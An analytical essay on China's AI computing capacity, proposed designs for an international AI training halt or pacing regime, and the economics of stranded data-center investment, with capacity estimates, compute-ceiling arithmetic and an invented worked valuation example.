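# Chinese data-center investment and a global halt on AI training

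## What China has built, and the argument about stranded investment

China has the world's second-largest stock of computing capacity. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put its share at 21 percent in September 2026, against 46 percent for the United States (Li 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). A growing part of that capacity is in what Chinese officials call intelligent computing centers (智算中心), data centers built around AI chips. The national planning commission put such centers on its list of new infrastructure in 2020, and city governments, state telecom carriers, technology companies and private investors have invested in them since.

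That spending matters for proposals for a training halt, an international agreement that would stop the training of AI models beyond a set limit. No such halt is in force. If governments agreed on one, some of China's equipment might lose its customers before it had earned back its cost. Economists call the part that future earnings can no longer cover a stranded cost. The worry is that the equipment's owners would press Beijing to stay out of the agreement. How seriously to take that worry depends on what the equipment does, how much of it there is and who owns it.

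### Training and inference

Training is the computation that produces an AI model or improves it. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model to answer users.

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, chips run text through the model, compare its predictions with the words that actually follow, and adjust each parameter to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). No single chip could hold a large model or process that much text in a useful time, so developers split the work among thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange results at every step before starting the next, so a slow connection or a failed chip holds up all the others. Developers therefore put training chips close together and connect them with very fast networks.

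The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, describes the scale of AI training in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), its study of how China's AI centers serve their users. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, takes several thousand to more than ten thousand chips running for weeks or months, and accounts for 90 to 99 percent of the compute used to train a large model. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia chips for 100 days. Even a well-run cluster reaches only 40 to 50 percent of its theoretical speed during pretraining.

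Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, also counts as training but needs far less computing power. CAICT estimates that a center with about 100 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) can fine-tune models of around ten billion parameters, and many of China's local centers do this. Whether a halt would apply to them depends on where it set the limit.

Inference is much easier to divide up than training. Each user's question is independent of the next, so one server or a small group can answer it without waiting for the others. Memory, bandwidth and delay matter more than raw computing speed. CAICT puts the typical tolerable delay at 50 milliseconds for text chat and 200 for image generation. Operators can therefore spread inference over many modest sites, provided those sites have good connections to their users.

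Two things complicate this picture. First, carriers have begun to train models across separate sites. China Unicom trained a model over a distance of 300 kilometers and kept at least 95 percent of the effective compute of a single cluster, and China Mobile reported more than 98 percent in a trial with a 70-billion-parameter model. These were the carriers' own trials, and 70 billion parameters is well below the hundreds of billions that CAICT expects of a foundation model, so they do not show that scattered local centers could together train a frontier model. Second, the same chips can often do both training and inference. CAICT notes that centers tend to choose training chips for inference on large models because those chips have more memory, and some centers shift capacity between training and inference as demand changes.

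### How capacity is counted

Chinese officials usually measure compute in exaflops (10^18 operations per second, written EFLOPS in official documents). Beijing Municipal Government guidance equates one exaflop with the output of about two million ordinary laptops. The unit is ambiguous because a chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. AI work can use less precise numbers, which AI chips process much faster. Nvidia rates its A100, a chip from 2020, at 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers (FP32) and 312 trillion, sixteen times as many, with 16-bit numbers (FP16).

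A change in numerical precision probably explains an odd jump in the official figures. The industry ministry put intelligent computing at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), and at 748 in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Digital China Summit (2025). China did not install some 650 exaflops of chips in three months. The ministry's older totals were in FP32, while the newer national figures are in FP16, as Gao (2026) specifies for the end of 2025 in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. The Summit's page also gives the 748 as 35 percent of all Chinese computing. That would make the total more than 2,100 exaflops, but the ministry had counted 280 at the end of 2024. The page seems to combine a number from the new series with a percentage from the old one.

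Comparisons with supercomputers go wrong in the same way. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared a ministry figure of 1,882 exaflops with the machines China has entered in the Top500 ranking, which uses a more demanding standard. According to the article, the ministry figure would be between 120 and 230 exaflops on that standard.

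Counts also differ in what they include. For 2023, CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025) gives 230 exaflops (FP32) of computing of all kinds in China's data centers, and 435 (also FP32) when it counts every server shipped in the previous six years. The larger number includes machines outside the monitored facilities and is based on the assumption that servers stay in use for six years.

Analysts outside China tend to count chips. Because chips vary so much, they convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, adds up legal imports (about 460,000 H100-equivalents), smuggled chips (452,000), Chinese-made chips (904,000) and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad (about a million). The total is 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The smuggled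 count is especially uncertain; *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 660,000.

Excluding the rented chips, about 1.8 million H100-equivalents would be inside China. The official total for the end of 2025 is 1.59 million petaflops, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, since an H100 performs roughly one petaflop in FP16. The two estimates use largely separate methods, so their rough agreement is some reason to believe the official total.

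Nick Corvino estimated the total from demand in the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and also reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents. He estimated that 558,000 were in use and assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are busy at any moment. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the total depends on that assumption. At 10 percent it would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million.

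Builders and landlords measure a data center's capacity in gigawatts, meaning the power it can supply to its equipment. This reflects the buildings and grid connections, whether or not any AI chips are installed.

### The size of the fleet

China's intelligent computing capacity was 788 exaflops in June 2025, by CAICT's count. It had reached 1,590 by the end of that year, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and 2,185 by June 2026, according to *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). The latest figure, from Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026), is 2,592 at the end of September 2026. The ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

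Only a small number of sites could pretrain a large model by themselves. CAICT sets the threshold for this at roughly 10,000 AI chips, and Xinhua counts 52 facilities with more than 10,000 each, up from 42 at the end of 2025. A halt limited to the largest training runs would affect those sites most directly.

The most detailed count of buildings and power comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the data behind it. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) went building by building through more than 1,000 facilities for *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, which puts China's data centers at over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. Another 20 gigawatts or so have delivery dates, and about 30 more have only been announced. The paper also reports that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ 15-fold.

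Most of those 24 gigawatts are probably not for AI. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's 15 million H100-equivalents needed a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that ratio, the 1.8 million in China would need little more than one gigawatt. Older and Chinese-made chips use more power for the same work, and China has added many chips since, but even if AI needed five gigawatts, most of the capacity would be for ordinary servers or sitting empty. Multiplying all 24 gigawatts by the price per gigawatt of an AI data center would therefore greatly overstate the loss.

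Four kinds of owner matter here:

- Local governments, often through companies they own, have built intelligent computing centers for nearby firms, universities and public agencies, and CAICT finds wide differences in how heavily these centers are used.
- The state telecom carriers, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, own about a third of national data-center capacity.
- Technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance buy chips for their own models and cloud services, but they do not always own the buildings: ByteDance occupies about a fifth of delivered capacity and rents nearly all of it.
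- Private landlords such as GDS and VNET lease out halls and power, while rental firms and speculators buy servers to hire out.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that China's investment would stand in the way of a halt has five premises.

1. Chinese governments and companies have sunk large sums in computing for AI.
2. A training halt would remove much of the demand for that computing.
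3. The equipment could not earn back its cost in other work.
4. The loss would fall on provinces and companies that have influence in Beijing.
5. Their pressure would harden Beijing against limits on AI.

The conclusion needs all five premises, and some are much easier to defend than others. Few people would dispute that the sums are large, but only money already spent is sunk. The 30 gigawatts that have only been announced have cost little so far. Everlyn and colleagues say Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data center in under a year. If so, they need not commit money far ahead.

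Whether a halt would remove much demand depends first on how much of the computing is training. Corvino estimates that China uses about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training and 431,000 for inference, so training takes a little under a quarter of the capacity in use. The estimate rests on DeepSeek's published figure for one training run, raised by half for likely underreporting, and on guesses about how many runs other laboratories make. A Chinese company at the frontier could be far more exposed than the national average, since OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Training's national share is likely to fall, and a China Telecom researcher quoted by Li expects inference to make up 80 percent of the Chinese market by 2029. A halt could also reduce demand for inference, because customers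 may use AI less if the models stop improving.

The size of the loss depends mostly on whether a cluster can do other work. A cluster that can switch to answering users' queries keeps some of its income, though prices may fall if many clusters switch at once. A remote center with old chips and no customers cannot switch, but it also had little income to lose, and a halt would not cause its losses. The relevant figure is the attributable loss, which is the asset's value without a halt minus its value with one.

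The last two premises are about politics. A large loss can still fall on people whom Beijing ignores, and people with influence may ask for compensation instead of opposing the agreement.

The answer also depends on the date. In 2025 many centers were mostly idle and had little income for a halt to take away. By the end of 2026 good chips were scarce, so their owners had more to lose but also more inference customers to fall back on. The shortage was limited to advanced equipment. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, described a lack of advanced capacity in July while lower-grade equipment was still underused. In November Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, gave the same diagnosis in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, and attributed part of the problem to the fact that training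 needs large clusters while inference needs small ones.

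## What a global training halt would forbid

How much demand a halt would remove depends on its terms, and governments have not agreed on any. Researchers and AI companies have proposed limits of four broad kinds:

- A run ceiling forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of operations. It leaves inference free.
- A cluster limit forbids groups of AI chips above a set size outside monitored sites. It normally comes with a run ceiling.
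- A chip stop adds a ban on making or selling new AI chips.
- Pacing slows the development of the strongest models by agreement but leaves training legal. It is not a training halt in the strict sense, but it is the version that leading AI companies support.

These designs would affect the owners of equipment very differently.

| Design | Existing chips | Inference | Small training and fine-tuning | Unfinished buildings | End date |
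|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ceiling | Stay in use | Free | Legal below the ceiling | Builders can finish and fill them | None unless the parties set one |
| Cluster limit | Larger clusters only in monitored sites | Continues under monitoring | Legal below low thresholds | Useful if they qualify as monitored sites | When the parties judge development safe |
| Chip stop | Stay in use, without replacements | Shrinks as chips fail | Depends on the accompanying ceiling | No new chips to fill them | None unless the parties set one |
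| Pacing | Stay in use | Free, unless a government blocks a model | Largely unaffected | Builders can finish and fill them | None; waits restart with each new model |

Ceilings on training runs limit the total number of operations (often written FLOP), whereas a data center's exaflops measure its speed. For pretraining, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens the model reads, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those count.

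A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak FP16 speed would need 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, 29 days for 10^25 and three days for 10^24. GPT-4's training run would have taken about 3 × 10^25 operations if its 25,000 chips were A100s.

### A ceiling on each run

A ceiling on the size of individual runs would not necessarily reduce the total amount of training. A developer that could not do one run of 10^26 operations could use the same chips for ten runs of 10^25, if the ceiling allowed runs of that size. A ban on the largest runs might therefore reduce demand for training much less than one would expect.

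The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses it to decide which developers have safety duties, though the law does not forbid larger runs. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, supported that law, but its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said some of these models had advanced the frontier. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and said Anthropic had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June.

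A ceiling of 10^26 would have allowed most of the year's models from Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

A fixed ceiling would also become less restrictive over time. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, which let developers build a stronger model with the same number of operations. The parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling to preserve its effect, so the owner of a large training cluster could not be sure that a run legal this year would be legal the next.

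### A limit on unmonitored clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting the size of training runs and banning dangerous AI research. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. The restrictions would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

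The thresholds are far lower than Anthropic's. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives them as follows:

- Training runs above 10^22 operations require monitoring.
- Post-training (further training of a model after pretraining) is illegal above 10^23 operations.
- Any training above 10^24 operations is illegal.
- The treaty covers chip clusters from 16 H100-equivalents up.

The cluster threshold is low because even a few chips can do a lot of training if they run long enough. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would reach 10^22 operations in 18 days, 10^23 in six months, and 10^24 in about five years. MIRI chose the numbers to exclude most household use. It estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them equal 48 to 160 home machines.

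Nearly every intelligent computing center in China would be above that limit. A 100-petaflop center, the size that CAICT associates with fine-tuning models of around ten billion parameters, is equivalent to about 100 H100s if the figure is in FP16. Fine-tuning such a model on ten billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, well below the monitoring threshold. But if the whole center worked on one job, it would reach 10^22 operations in three days and the post-training limit in about a month. So the center could keep its ordinary customers under supervision, but it could not take on long post-training jobs.

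Location could matter more to a county-level center than the thresholds. Inspectors could watch a few large sites more easily than hundreds of small ones. If the parties required owners to gather their chips in a few places, a county-level center could lose its chips to a bigger site and be left with an empty building, even though inference remained legal. Builders of unfinished sites would face the same problem, since a site that did not qualify for monitoring could hold only a handful of chips.

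Any final agreement could differ a good deal from this draft. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers similar provisions as an illustration, and its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

### A stop on new chips

A ban on new chips would make the other limits easier to enforce, because inspectors would have a fixed stock of chips to track. It could also benefit owners of existing chips at first, since advanced chips were already scarce in China in late 2026 and the ban would raise the rental value of those in service.

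Chipmakers and owners of half-finished data centers would bear the loss. A data center with power and cooling but no chips earns very little, and its owner could fill it only by moving chips from somewhere else. The roughly 20 gigawatts of Chinese capacity with delivery dates would be exposed to this loss, although much of it is probably for ordinary servers, which a ban on AI chips would not cover.

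By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese-made chips supply about half of the AI computing power inside China. A ban on making chips would end that domestic supply, while a ban on selling them across borders would leave it in place.

The effect of a halt also depends on its length. If servers last about six years, as CAICT assumes, a six-year ban on chip manufacture would leave most of the chips that serve users worn out and unreplaced, even if the agreement allowed inference. A one-year halt would mostly delay new data centers.

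### Pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026), a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

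*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law for frontier AI. Its most novel rule would make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build a better successor. It would not delay a model's release to customers, so it would not by itself reduce inference.

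Under other parts of the proposed law, governments could block both releases and internal training runs, and capability thresholds would hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) says the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small training runs and local fine-tuning would be largely outside them.

Anthropic has started with much shorter waits of its own. It will not use a new frontier model to improve later ones for the first 14 days after training, and it has delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

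Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would set it back only two to three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Both estimates come from the group's own model and have wide uncertainty. Lifland favors a longer slowdown. Olle Häggström is more critical. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the plan to easing off the accelerator in fog near a cliff, when the driver needs to stop.

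Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. Stephen Downes, who quotes both principles, thinks this amounts to no limit (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*).

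OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as a way to set such limits. Perplexity measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text, so a stronger model has a lower score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports sharing the data but points out that the measure does not capture anything a model learns after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game it.

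*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the version of pacing with the clearest consequences for chips. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, auditors would check the disclosures, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. In the paper's worked example, a company's share for that purpose falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. No chip has to sit idle, but the company has more than two and a half times as much inference to sell and may have to cut its prices to sell it.

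A global training halt would not bind Chinese companies unless Beijing joined. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic has said that a credible slowdown would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify one another's compliance.

### Chinese models under the ceilings

The leading Chinese developers have trained with much less compute than the best-known thresholds allow. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, according to its December 2024 technical report, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The report's figure of 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips is consistent with this, since it implies that the chips ran at about a third of their peak FP16 speed. Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Beijing company Moonshot, has 32 billion active parameters and was trained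 on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 operations.

Both runs used about a thirtieth of the compute that a ceiling of 10^26 would have allowed. A ceiling of 10^25 would also have allowed them, but MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 would have forbidden them. Chinese developers have probably used more compute since. If their largest runs have grown tenfold, to about 3 × 10^25, they would now be forbidden if Anthropic's proposed threshold were a ban, but would still be well under 10^26.

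The smallest of China's 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips would each need most of a year to reach 10^26 operations even if all their chips were H100s, and many Chinese chips are slower. A Chinese company could reach that total sooner with a larger cluster or with chips rented abroad, so a ceiling would have to apply to companies as well as sites.

backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a dangerous model might need few enough chips to escape notice. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. He guesses that a model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still need about 10^26 operations, even with this year's better methods. If he is right, a ceiling of 10^25 operations would keep Chinese developers well short of that level for now, but it would also forbid some of their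 largest training runs.

### Reinforcement learning and split runs

A ceiling that counted only pretraining would miss reinforcement learning, in which a pretrained model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model toward the better ones. DeepSeek used this method to turn V3 into its R1 reasoning model. It reported a cost of $294,000 at $2 per H800 chip-hour, which implies about 147,000 chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 5 × 10^23 operations in that time. MIRI's limit on post-training would therefore have forbidden the work unless the chips had averaged less than a fifth of their peak speed. A ceiling of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would have allowed it, even with V3's pretraining included.

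Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference. In much of the work, a model generates answers just as it does for customers, and the difference is what the developer does with the answers afterward. Larsen and Dean's example disclosure deals with this by separating out the customer traffic that a company later trains on. An agreement that left inference unrestricted would need a similar rule, or a data center could do much of the work of training while claiming to serve users.

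China's carriers have reported training across separate sites with little loss of efficiency, so a developer could split a large run among several centers that each looked harmless. A run ceiling would cover this if it counted every operation that goes into the model, wherever the chips are, but inspectors at one site would see only part of the total. Developers could also get around the cluster limit by splitting a run among smaller groups of chips. A hundred hidden groups of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 operations in about 18 days if they worked as well as one cluster, though ordinary connections would make them much slower. To cover this case, the treaty would have to treat groups that train together as one cluster.

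Developers can also split a run over time. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably keep pretraining models they have already released. If each stage counted as a new run, a company could pass any ceiling in steps, so the count would have to include the original model's training and all training since.

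## Idle, obsolete and stranded equipment

What a limit would cost an owner also depends on the condition of the equipment when the limit takes effect. Reports on Chinese computing centers often run together three conditions:

- Idle equipment has no customer now.
- Obsolete equipment still works, but newer chips do the same job more cheaply.
- Stranded equipment will not earn back the rest of its cost.

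Equipment can be idle, obsolete or stranded without being the other two. A cluster that went online last month may be idle now but earn back its full cost once tenants arrive. Several newer generations of chip outperform Nvidia's A100, but CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has signed contracts running into 2029 for A100s from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

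The Chinese data-center landlord GDS is an example of a company with sites that were stranded but not idle. GDS (2026) reports that it wrote down data centers in leased properties by 1.56 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2025, because prices had fallen and the leases had only a fixed time left to run. At the end of that year, customers had committed to 93 percent of the company's space in service and were using 75.5 percent. Those rates cover the whole company, so the sites it wrote down may have been emptier. Still, GDS takes such a loss only when it expects a site's undiscounted future cash flows to fall short of its book value.

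Accountants treat idleness and obsolescence as reasons to check for a loss. Under the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB)'s *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004), a company that finds either sign must estimate what it can still recover by selling the asset or by using it. It records a loss only if the higher of those two amounts is below the book value. China's finance ministry (财政部) set the same test in *企业会计准则第 8 号* (2006), which lists obsolescence and idleness as separate warning signs.

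### Where the term comes from

American regulators spoke of stranded costs in the 1990s, when states opened their electricity markets to competition and the owners of some power plants could no longer charge enough to recover the cost of building them. Climate analysts took up the idea in the 2010s, arguing that governments could not meet their climate targets unless companies left much of their coal, oil and gas in the ground, which would make those reserves and the equipment around them worth far less than investors believed.

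Caldecott's *Introduction to Special Issue*, an overview for a finance journal, compares definitions of stranded assets. The International Energy Agency's definition covers investments that stop earning an economic return before the end of the life investors assumed when they made them. The Carbon Tracker Initiative, a climate-finance group, adds that this happens because of the move to a low-carbon economy. The most widely used definition, which Caldecott and colleagues proposed in 2013, covers assets that have suffered "unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion to liabilities".

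The definition covers only unanticipated or premature losses of value, so a chip that loses most of its price in five years is not stranded if its buyer expected that. Caldecott also points out that stranding is an ordinary part of economic development, as when railways replaced canals. Newer chips likewise strand older ones every few years, with or without a treaty.

Computing also differs from coal in that a company can sell its coal later if the policy changes, but cannot sell chip-hours that went unused during the interruption.

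### Chips and buildings

Chips lose most of their value within several years. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running language models on second-hand chips, tracked the prices of two Nvidia chips. By March 2026, a V100, released in 2018, sold for $60, 99.4 percent below its launch price. An A100, released in 2020, sold for $1,900, a fall of 84.2 percent. The paper fits the prices to the curve P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β), where P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age and τ sets the time scale. The fitted β is above 1, which means the chips lose value faster as they age.

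GPUs become obsolete more because of competition from newer chips than because of physical wear. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight, while the chips still worked. An American supercomputing center replaced only six of 1,056 A100s and H100s, over 895 days for the A100s and 146 for the H100s. SemiAnalysis puts the output of Nvidia's Blackwell chips on the most advanced models at 30 times that of the H100 generation a year earlier, though some of that gain probably comes from better software.

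A chip's second-hand price can understate its worth to the company that runs it. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes a chip's exit value (what a buyer would pay today) from its value in use (the present value of the cash it will help its owner earn). The used market is thin, and specialized equipment may fetch little simply because few other companies need it.

Buildings and power systems last for decades. At Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, operators run chips intensively for five or six years and then move them to lighter work. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) therefore assumes a ten-year life for chips there, 20 years for the cooling system and 25 for the power equipment. Company accounts show a similar gap. 数智猿 (2026), in *数据中心，面临折旧“悬崖”？*, a column on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, collected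 these accounting lives from company reports:

| Company | Servers and computing equipment | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 50 years |
| Tencent | 2 to 10 years | 20 to 50 years |
| Baidu | 6 years | 43 to 45 years |
| Alphabet | 6 years | 7 to 40 years |

The server figures cover all servers, not just AI chips. An accounting life is only an estimate of how long the equipment will be economically useful.

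A two-year halt would therefore use up a third of a six-year chip's life but only 8 percent of the life of power equipment built for 25 years. A permanent loss of customers would hurt building owners more, since it could cost them decades of income and chip owners only a few years. Advance notice would help chip owners most. If governments announced a limit three years ahead, a company that spreads the cost of its chips evenly over five years would have depreciated 60 percent of that cost before the limit began.

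### The formulas

An asset's value V is the discounted sum of what it will earn in the years it has left:

V = Σ (uₜ × Rₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)^t, for t = 1 to T

Here u is utilization (the share of capacity customers pay for), R is the yearly rent at full occupancy, C is the yearly running cost, r is the discount rate and T is the number of years left. If the sum is negative, the owner can close the center, so V cannot fall below zero, ignoring resale value and the cost of closing.

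With K for the unrecovered cost, V₀ for the value without a halt and V_H for the value with one, the two losses are:

Stranded cost = K − V, or zero if V is larger

Attributable loss = V₀ − V_H

*Electric Utilities* (Cohen 1998), a US Congressional Budget Office primer, describes both calculations for power plants. If a plant stays open, its stranded cost is its unrecovered cost minus its discounted expected net income. If it closes, the whole unrecovered cost is stranded. The attributable loss corresponds to another method in the primer, which compares a utility's expected revenue under the old rules with its revenue under the new ones.

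Stranded cost and lost future profit can differ widely. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that a new data center's revenues and profits typically exceed the initial outlay after only a few quarters. If a halt came after that, the owner would have no stranded cost but could still lose a great deal of future profit.

Utilization matters so much because most of a chip's cost is fixed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) calculates the purchase cost per useful hour as P / (Y × 8,760 × u), where P is the price, Y the years over which the owner spreads it, 8,760 the hours in a year and u the utilization rate. Before power and maintenance, a chip that cost 120,000 yuan and lasts three years costs its owner 4.6 yuan per useful hour if customers use it all the time, 5.7 yuan at 80 percent utilization and 22.8 yuan at 20 percent.

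### An invented example

Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that two data centers each have 400 million yuan of unrecovered cost and four years of life left. Each costs 30 million yuan a year to run and would earn 200 million a year in rent if full. One is 80 percent full and the other 20 percent. A halt then cuts the use of both by three eighths and rents by a quarter.

| Million yuan | Busy center | Mostly empty center |
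|---|---|---|
| Use without a halt | 80% | 20% |
| Yearly income after running costs | 130 | 10 |
| Value without a halt | 520 | 40 |
| Stranded cost without a halt | 0 | 360 |
| Use under a halt | 50% | 12.5% |
| Yearly income after running costs | 45 | −11.25, so it closes |
| Value under a halt | 180 | 0 |
| Stranded cost under a halt | 220 | 400 |
| **Attributable loss** | **340** | **40** |

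Once the halt begins, the two centers have 620 million yuan of stranded cost between them, of which 360 million was already lost before the halt. The halt itself costs the owners 380 million. Nearly nine tenths of that falls on the owner of the busy center, which loses 220 million it had expected to recover and another 120 million in profit.

Because V cannot fall below zero, a halt cannot reduce a center's value by more than the center would have been worth without it. Emptier centers are worth less, so they have less to lose. Discounting at 8 percent a year changes the amounts, but the busy center still loses more, about 282 million compared with 33 million for the empty one. The example treats running costs as fixed, but a real center's power bill falls when it is used less, so it might stay open with fewer customers.

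How much a halt would cost owners depends on the use they can expect in the future, which may differ from today's. GDS notes that new data centers usually take several years to fill. If the second center were new, and went from 20 percent full in its first year to 50 percent in its second and 80 percent after that, it would be worth 340 million without a halt, and its owner would have much more to lose. Reports that many Chinese centers were mostly idle in 2024 and 2025 therefore don't show how much a halt would cost their owners, unless the reports also show whether customers were on the way.

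### Money already spent

The formula for V leaves out the 400 million yuan because the owner cannot get it back by closing the center. The choice to keep running depends only on future income and costs. Cohen describes the same rule for power plants, which generally stay open as long as the price covers fuel, operation and maintenance. The busy center in the example would keep operating through the halt for 45 million a year, even though it could never repay its cost. Halting training would therefore not take most such chips out of use.

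The money already spent still matters to lenders. If the busy center's owner had borrowed the 400 million and owed 100 million a year in principal, it could pay from its 130 million of income before the halt, but not from 45 million afterward. The empty center's owner, with the same debt and 10 million a year of income, could not pay even without a halt. A halt would therefore turn the busy center's loan into a bad debt and expose the empty center's loan as one already. Real companies can owe large sums. GDS alone had 42.6 billion yuan of long-term debt at the end of 2025.

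Past spending also matters to the managers and officials who approved it. Under the Chinese accounting standard, a write-down reduces that year's profit, and the company can never reverse the write-down. The international standard allows reversals for most assets. A Chinese company that wrote down its chips during a temporary halt could not restore their value in its Chinese accounts when the halt ended, so its managers have a reason to resist anything that would force a write-down. An official responsible for an empty center might instead favor a halt, because it would offer an explanation for losses that had already happened.

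The choice of measure would also affect any claim for compensation. The empty center's owner could ask for 400 million yuan based on its stranded cost, although the halt had caused only 40 million of the loss. Cohen concluded that compensating American utilities was more about fairness and politics than economic efficiency, and that the case for it was stronger where regulators had pushed companies to invest.

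### Why old chips might hold their value

A halt could also raise V by slowing obsolescence. New chips make old ones uneconomic by doing the same work for less, and new models make them unsuitable by outgrowing their memory. A run ceiling would mainly affect the models. If developers could no longer train ever larger ones, an old chip that could serve today's best model might keep serving it for years. A chip stop would also remove the competition from new chips.

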